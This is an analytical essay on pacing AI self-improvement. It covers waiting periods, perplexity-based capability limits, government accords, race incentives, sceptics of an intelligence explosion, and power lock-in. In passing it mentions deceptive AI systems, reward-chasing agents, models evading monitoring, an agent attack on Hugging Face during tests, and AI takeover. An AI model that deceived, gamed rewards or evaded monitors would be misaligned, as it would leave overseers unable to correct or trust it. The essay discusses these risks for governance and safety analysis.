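Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a proposal to slow self-improvement with a waiting period. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. The proposal's advocate compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He argues that banning all self-improvement would make little sense because AI companies have for years used models for mundane parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter data. But he thinks no company should attempt full recursive self-improvement, and the waiting period is meant to separate that from the mundane uses.

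Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving AI capabilities, though it may use it for safety research. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model, from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

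How much this slows self-improvement depends heavily on the length of the wait. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Added to a three-month run, a 14-day wait makes each generation about 15 per cent longer, while a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. If AI found ways to make training almost instantaneous, only the wait would slow self-improvement. There could then be four generations a year with 90-day waits, six with 60-day waits and 26 with 14-day waits. If each generation doubled the speed of research, then after a year research would be 16 times as fast with 90-day waits, 64 times as fast with 60-day waits and about 67 million times as fast with 14-day waits.

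Even a short wait would prevent the infinity in Yudkowsky's four-year sum. But it would limit only how often a new generation can join the research, not how much better each generation is. The previous model could also keep working during the wait, and a company might make many improvements, each too small to count as significant. Amodei's fifth principle, the safety thresholds, would have to deal with those gaps.

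The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add 84 days in total. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop the car.

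By the same arithmetic, the waits that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 360 to 540 days if nothing advanced during them, which is a generous assumption. That is close to the extra year or two he hopes for. Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer waits unless its competitors do too. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so.

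Amodei presents the 14 days as only a small first step. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Favaro and Clark had argued that a company pausing alone would change who was in front but achieve little else. Their argument is good if the company that takes the lead is less careful than the one that stopped, but weaker if the stop would alarm governments into acting, which is what Häggström and others who favour a unilateral stop are counting on.

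### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposes to limit how capable models become, and leaves the timing open. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

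log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

On OpenAI's internal code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and later fell below 0.8. Pachocki says that when it reached about 0.76, the models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

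He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He worries that AI could make a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring would not keep up.

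Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed this into a broader proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they ask every frontier company to make the same commitment.

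The proposal leaves out most of what an enforceable agreement would need. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal also relies on agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wants legislation.

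On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the equivalent measurements for Claude. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that perplexity alone could not contain the risks. His main reason was reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. It can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score at all. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

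| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it becomes a target, and to rely more on reinforcement learning if only pretraining is restricted. Badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores, so the limit might encourage the kind of training most likely to cause misalignment. He would rather combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps build the next.

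Pachocki had already conceded much of this. He wrote that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, that scores from different companies are hard to compare, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that minimum, a small improvement could mean a large jump in intelligence. He also proposed using perplexity with other measurements, so the two men disagree mainly about how much weight to give it.

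OpenAI's own history suggests that supervision should not rely heavily on perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though reasoning models transformed what AI could do in that time. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress. Such a limit does have one advantage over the limits on computation in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because perplexity falls when developers find a way to train a better model with the same number of operations.

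### What governments have agreed to

Chan and colleagues wrote the fullest set of recommendations for governments. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki and Clark, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The group argues that policymakers must prepare measures before an intelligence explosion and activate them as evidence comes in.

Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside the companies, through mandatory reports and independent auditors. They also want governments to develop ways to constrain automated research. These might include limits on how much capabilities can rise in a given period, requirements to isolate some systems from the internet, and arrangements with data centres to pause particular research projects. Finally, they want society to be better prepared for the consequences, with emergency plans and stronger checks on how governments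 use AI.

They argue for extra time partly because defences can be slower than threats. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

They also recommend international agreements, ways to verify them, and clarity about whether and how countries would deter each other from rapidly expanding automated research. They cite *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, on all three. For the nearer term, IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

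Governments have done much less than this. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

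Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast AI may advance. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is useful for pacing mainly because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law.

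Amodei also welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents to help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. A hotline can help with this, but it does not commit either country to slow down.

Chinese officials may be more receptive to such an agreement than Americans assume when they argue that the two countries are in an AI race. In November 2023 China joined the United States and more than 20 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. China's signature makes it harder to claim that its leaders have never considered the danger, though it is not an offer to slow down.

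### The incentive to defect

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a company or country that secretly carried on while others paused could take the lead. Even advocates of pacing have found it hard to practise. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, during a period that included Amodei's September essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

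The incentive to race depends partly on whether companies believe they could control the AI they built. Suppose two companies would rather both go slowly than both race. If they expect that racing alone would give the winner a powerful AI it could control, each still has a reason to break an agreement to go slowly, and only inspection and penalties will hold them to it. If they expect that the winner would probably lose control of its AI, each has little to gain from racing alone and can go slowly if it trusts the other to do the same. Evidence that fast self-improvement is dangerous would therefore make an agreement easier to keep.

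Trust between AI companies is currently missing. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models to work on safety and security. According to NDTV Profit, the company says that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it does not know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Altman and Brockman propose common standards because these would let a company be cautious without falling behind. Amodei adds that companies can also compete on safety. He says that when people turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it. This may help spread practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress.

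### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the companies calling for restraint want to profit from it. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay to its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot check the delay because they never saw the original date. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay to investors in October as a business risk. Its products still came out on schedule, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. *Same Song, New Ticker* does accept that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

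The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has compared Anthropic's words with its conduct. The list Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes deals for $500 billion of compute, a revised safety policy that drops unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or time, such as delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

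These suspicions are a good reason to discount promises that nobody can verify, but a weaker objection to a law that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. Amodei himself writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But a law could still favour the companies that helped write it.

On the day of Amodei's essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules for frontier developers would suit companies that can afford many lawyers and would keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured. In an intelligence explosion, a few months' advantage might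 produce the concentration of power that pacing is supposed to prevent.

Narrow, uniform rules, such as a 90-day wait for every frontier model, would reduce the risk by giving officials few opportunities to reward a friend or punish an enemy. But officials couldn't adjust a fixed wait after an alarming test result, so Amodei would let an agency extend it and let governments block unsafe models. Both powers would make pacing more useful in an emergency but also easier to abuse. Independent evaluators inside every company could help limit abuse, because they could tell whether officials were treating similar models differently.

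## The view that no explosion will come, or that errors can be corrected

Waiting periods, capability limits and bans are justified only if AI might otherwise advance too fast for people to correct their mistakes. Some doubt that it will because they expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns. Others argue that even a rapidly improving AI could change the world only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, which would leave time to notice and fix errors.

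### Why sustained growth needs an argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times as great as an average person's.

Predicting an intelligence explosion is a very strong claim about growth. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with world population, which also seemed to be growing towards infinity during the twentieth century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues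 published a model in which population became infinite by 2026. There are now a little over 8 billion people, and the projection Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts an explosion. He argues that the prediction starts with a low probability, so it needs strong evidence, and that this evidence must overcome four obstacles.

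One reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI researchers might work faster, but the remaining ideas would still get harder to find. Thorstad allows that this may matter little for advances just beyond current knowledge. Over many rounds of self-improvement, however, even a small decline in the returns to research would compound.

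Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If AI could do nine-tenths of a job instantly but could not speed up the rest, the whole job would go only ten times as fast. Physical limits are a third obstacle, since factories and power supplies take time to build and the parts of a chip are already approaching the size of atoms.

The last obstacle is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources put into it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would say that computers in 2022 were 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972.

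This last argument depends heavily on the choice of units. In chess, every 400 extra rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, so the same record can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. That weakens Thorstad's argument, but it is just as much a problem for predictions that intelligence will grow a thousandfold.

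### Answers to Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Each obstacle Thorstad raises is a reason to question that inference, though he does not rebut Good separately. Each machine might design a better successor but take longer to do so than the machine before it.

Chalmers gives the example of Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single moment in the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. Sceptics agree that progress can accelerate for a while. He also objects that Turing's advantage was in designing computers, not in general intelligence. Many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did, so the example does not show that more intelligence brings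 proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems.

Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Suppose the AI does the research itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. Then

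- if recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential;
- if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time;
- if recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, d*I*/d*t* is constant, and progress never accelerates at all.

Bostrom's explosive model assumes falling recalcitrance, meaning that AI systems become easier to improve. He reached this by supposing that their capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the history of computing does not fit this assumption, because capacity is not the same as intelligence and the effort was far from constant. By 2014, keeping chips on their historical trend took about 18 times as much research as in 1971.

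Bostrom also suggested ways recalcitrance might stay low, such as feeding a system far more data. Thorstad accepts that more data would help, but points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and is not superintelligent. Another of Bostrom's suggestions is that one clever software insight might be enough. That is possible, but Thorstad says it restates the hope for an explosion without giving evidence for it.

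### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's arguments are strongest against the growth he set out to attack, but the worry about governance requires much less growth. In his own example of a bottleneck, research still goes ten times as fast, so a decade of progress takes one year. Progress at that speed would outpace a legislature even without accelerating further. Such a burst might end well short of superintelligence, but it would still be an intelligence explosion.

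The standard of proof also depends on the decision. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 1 per cent chance, then sees evidence that is ten times likelier if an explosion is coming than if one is not. Their estimate should rise to about 9 per cent. They should still expect no explosion, but might reasonably take precautions against one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that whoever wants to restrict AI must justify doing so, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also distrust calculations like the one above. Car insurers can estimate risks from millions of past accidents, but nobody has comparable cases or a precise model for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

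Yudkowsky and Soares put the burden on the people building superintelligence because they think nobody would get a chance to correct an error. Altman and Brockman partly agree when they ask developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The dispute is partly about which mistake would be easier to undo. Governments can repeal a needless restriction, as the United States did with its controls on encryption software, but restrictions can grow and become entrenched.

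Thorstad thinks slower growth would weaken the case for urgent action because rivals could catch up and people could learn along the way. Work done now might also be wasted, just as safety methods for the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades might be useless for today's neural networks. Future generations would know more and have more resources. All this assumes that they would still be free to act, which is the point in dispute.

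### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be as transformative as electricity, but over decades. Their argument does not rely on AI progress slowing down. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that they are not AI sceptics and that the many bottlenecks between a new capability and its use slow AI's effects.

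A new AI method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations often have to change before they benefit. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt factories around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers.

The risk of hurting people slows the development and use of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but it took more than two decades because developers could not let early versions crash millions of times. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied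 partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

People can stop at each stage of this process, which is why it matters for irreversibility. A hospital that discovers a faulty tool can withdraw it. Problems can still become entrenched. The authors think this happened with social media, whose harms are much harder to trace to a product than a car crash is. But in most cases bad outcomes would arrive gradually enough for someone to object.

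Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change its environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but are far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg made a similar distinction between intelligence and "techne", the ability to solve problems using tools and other technology. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), they argued that machines would probably overtake human techne gradually, so human organisations could control them.

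Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may rise indefinitely. They want to stop capability from turning into power by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible where possible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. Such controls could work even if developers never learned to align AI reliably. People would stop using a robot that robbed a shop because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly, long before anyone would put it in charge of a factory.

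A deceptive system, like Bob in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, would not make such an obvious mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect deception by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems. This is plausible for systems that people understand reasonably well, but it gives less assurance about a successor that other AI systems designed.

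### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that a system's intelligence depends on its environment. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. Thorstad suggests this definition as one way to measure AI progress. A program that rewrote only its own code would still need new problems to practise on and people or tools to learn from. If these improved slowly, they would slow the program's progress.

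Chollet's argument is stronger against an AI that suddenly masters medicine or politics than against one that rapidly gets better at writing software, including the software for its successor. Developers can generate programming exercises and mathematics problems by the million, and a computer can check many of the answers immediately, but nobody can do the same with clinical trials or elections.

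James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing in *Science* in March 2026, expect intelligence to grow through many interacting agents, more like a society than like Good's single machine redesigning itself. This might give people more chances to correct errors, because they could set rules for how the agents interact and shut some down while keeping others. But many agents are not necessarily easier to govern than one, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

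Agüera y Arcas, a technology chief at Google, doubts the institutions that would have to set such rules. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), he says democracies, economies and legal systems were not designed to absorb AI at its present speed. Slow institutions delay both the harm that has to pass through them and the remedy, so they give people time to correct errors only if the harm develops at least as slowly as the institutions act.

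### Resilience in place of a single barrier

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is really normal. He was persuaded that it would change the labour market slowly, but not that its dangers would arrive slowly too. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption does not protect anyone from deliberate misuse.

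Kapoor and Narayanan propose to address misuse through resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years. Attackers could use them, but so could the software's maintainers, who had better access to it. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

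They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so they think restrictions would delay the spread by a few months at most. If society relied on restrictions alone, a cheaper way to train models could defeat them and leave it unprepared. They accept that a short delay can help if defenders use it to prepare, which is also part of the case for pacing.

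Governments have not done much of this preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is bad at all three. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk in the meantime.

Preparing for ordinary risks can also conflict with preparing for a superintelligence. In their 2025 essay, they recommended promoting competition and releasing models openly, so that defenders everywhere would have good AI, but acknowledged that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advised governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so open release is one of the few parts of their programme that is irreversible.

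Resilience works well for disasters that leave a functioning society behind. For example, it makes a cyberattack or an epidemic less likely to do permanent damage. But it cannot help anyone recover from extinction, and after a successful takeover it would help only if people still had the means to fight back.

### Fast research, slow adoption

Slow adoption elsewhere need not slow the research inside AI companies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects several parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, including the speed limits on AI progress and the idea that control without alignment is enough. An AI company can start using its new model on the day it is ready, without persuading a hospital to retrain its staff or waiting for a medical regulator.

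Adoption has been fast inside AI companies. Dean Ball reported in February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, that the leading American companies had begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. He expected each company's workforce to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with nearly all of the workers being AI. The rest of the economy could look quite normal while this was happening. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) similarly objects that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not show they will continue to resemble those of past technologies.

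In a 2025 guide to their views in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the limits on an AI system's power are mostly outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. It would still need electricity, equipment and permission to act. This argument is good as long as people can withhold those things, but it is weaker against a system that can break into other people's computers and take what it needs.

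The guide also claimed that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample. It began in tests, before any customer had adopted the agents, so customers' caution would have come too late to prevent it.

Some sceptics expect bottlenecks inside AI companies to slow self-improvement. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI has become central to AI development, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. A researcher can direct three or four agents very productively, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas, and however good the models get, people will still argue over who gets the expensive computers. The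 futurist Ramez Naam likewise accepts that the feedback loop exists, but estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Obstacles like these may delay an explosion without preventing it. A shortage of people to assign tasks would stop limiting progress once AI could assign them well, and a shortage of chips would ease once someone built more factories. Lambert thinks that AI managers would soon have the same trouble coordinating other AIs, which may be true, but those systems do not exist yet. Thorstad does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. Even a delay would help institutions, though, because they could prepare much better in twenty years than in two.

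### Claims that 2026 has overtaken

Sceptical claims from 2025 about what AI had done so far have aged much worse than the arguments about growth. In November 2025 Mohamed El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the self-improvement Good described had never occurred, and that people had come up with every major recent advance in AI design. He was right that nobody had seen a sustained, fully autonomous loop. But he treated AI's part in its own development as negligible, and within months that was plainly wrong.

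By early 2026 Claude was writing 70 to 90 per cent of the code for Anthropic's future models, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called recursive self-improvement in its broadest sense "a present phenomenon". Writing code is only part of research, so this falls well short of an explosion, but it means the feedback loop exists.

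El Louadi also argued that returns were collapsing, since annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that maximum, however quickly they improve at other tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor made testable claims too. In a 2025 essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. By the end of 2026 the best AI forecasters had roughly drawn level with professional human teams, so the prediction had not clearly failed but looked doubtful. They also wrote in their guide that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, a claim that is now defensible only if it means full recursive self-improvement. In their August 2026 essay, listed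 in *At a glance*, they found in two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

In September 2026 Narayanan set those limitations aside, because they might soon disappear, and argued that there would be no explosion even without them. He wrote that handing a task to AI does not necessarily automate it, and that automating every task does not necessarily speed up progress. Many software teams already had AI write nearly all their code, but they still needed engineers, and it was not clear that users had got better software. He also noted that scientific progress has slowed by most measures even as individual scientists have become more productive. If researchers all rely on similar models, their ideas may become more alike, which would slow progress further.

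The events of 2026 did not refute either argument, but the comparison with software has a weakness. Customers have to adopt a new product before they benefit from it, whereas a better AI model can help build its successor without anyone outside the company using it.

Narayanan's conclusion has moved somewhat closer to that of the advocates of pacing. He says that the human bottleneck is essential to keeping control, and that people could lose control if recursive self-improvement became fully automated. He thinks this closed loop would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute in a training run. The guide had already acknowledged in a footnote that he and Kapoor were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the normal-technology framework was correct "unless/until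 there's a discontinuity".

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams distinguishes two parts of predictions of superintelligence, a view about where AI is heading and a view about how fast and how far it will go. Sceptics who denied that AI would help to build AI were wrong about the direction. Thorstad's obstacles and Narayanan's bottlenecks concern speed and scale, and AI-written code does not refute them. But a company could remove the human bottleneck if it thought this would put it ahead, so Narayanan's optimism depends partly on people choosing to keep humans in that role.

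## The view that choices can become permanent without an explosion

Slow change gives people time to correct mistakes only if they keep the power to correct them. A fourth group argues that AI could take that power away at almost any pace of development, because rulers would no longer need the soldiers, officials and taxpayers that every government has depended on. Many in this group expect an intelligence explosion and think it would make the problem worse, but most of their argument does not require one.

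### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the supply of research labour. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 per cent a year. When they wrote, the research effort that AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability fell tenfold and developers had 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. AI's contribution was still too small for this to matter much. But once AI does as much research as people do, the total will grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

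They also work out a conservative case without self-improvement. It assumes that training runs stop getting bigger as soon as AI matches human researchers, and that AI does not speed up its own development. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the compute available for running AI doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or by a factor of about ten million in a decade.

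MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much progress research effort produces using a growth model in which ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The model implies that fitting a century of progress into a decade takes about a 600-fold increase in research effort. A rough check gives a similar figure. At 4 per cent a year, effort grows about 50-fold in a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes about ten times that, or roughly 500-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments are slow and equipment is scarce. Even in their conservative case, research effort grows a thousand times more than this requirement.

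Their allowance for slow experiments is a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can make up for the delays. If a drug trial takes three years, no number of researchers can finish it in three months. They answer that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug development lagged. That answer preserves the calculation, but a century of progress made mostly in software would upset fewer institutions than the last century's mixture of antibiotics, aircraft and atomic bombs, though it could still include new cyberweapons and much better surveillance. The calculation also starts when AI has already matched human researchers, so it does not show how soon such a decade would begin.

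To show what such a decade might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops its first atomic bomb three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

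### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that could make the future much better or worse depending on how people handle them. AI takeover is one, but many of the others have little to do with how developers build AI. One insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, so a government or company might build such a force in secret. Societies may also have to decide whether AI systems can have experiences and what rights they should have. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, most political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest, and the new majority could block any change to the rule.

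MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems will arrive too early to be left to an aligned superintelligence. A small group could seize a country with the help of only moderately capable AI, and a superintelligence built afterwards would belong to that group. Many people would rather align a superintelligence first and then ask it what to do about everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for some problems, such as finding new drugs, which AI may soon do far better than people can by hand.

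Some solutions also take years, however fast AI can think. Treaties, for example, are slow to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives serve for years at a time, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in their posts. Rules made now can also set precedents. The norms that countries are currently working out for autonomous weapons will affect how large their drone armies become.

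Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each think they might win a race to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, since even a small share would be enormous. They could agree in advance to share. After the race, the winner would have no reason to make such a deal and little reason to keep one it had already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard.

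### How AI could preserve a regime

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in his post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he counted this among the weakest parts of his case and called his account of it "pretty hand-wavy". He relied on some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel and had no detailed technical report to draw on.

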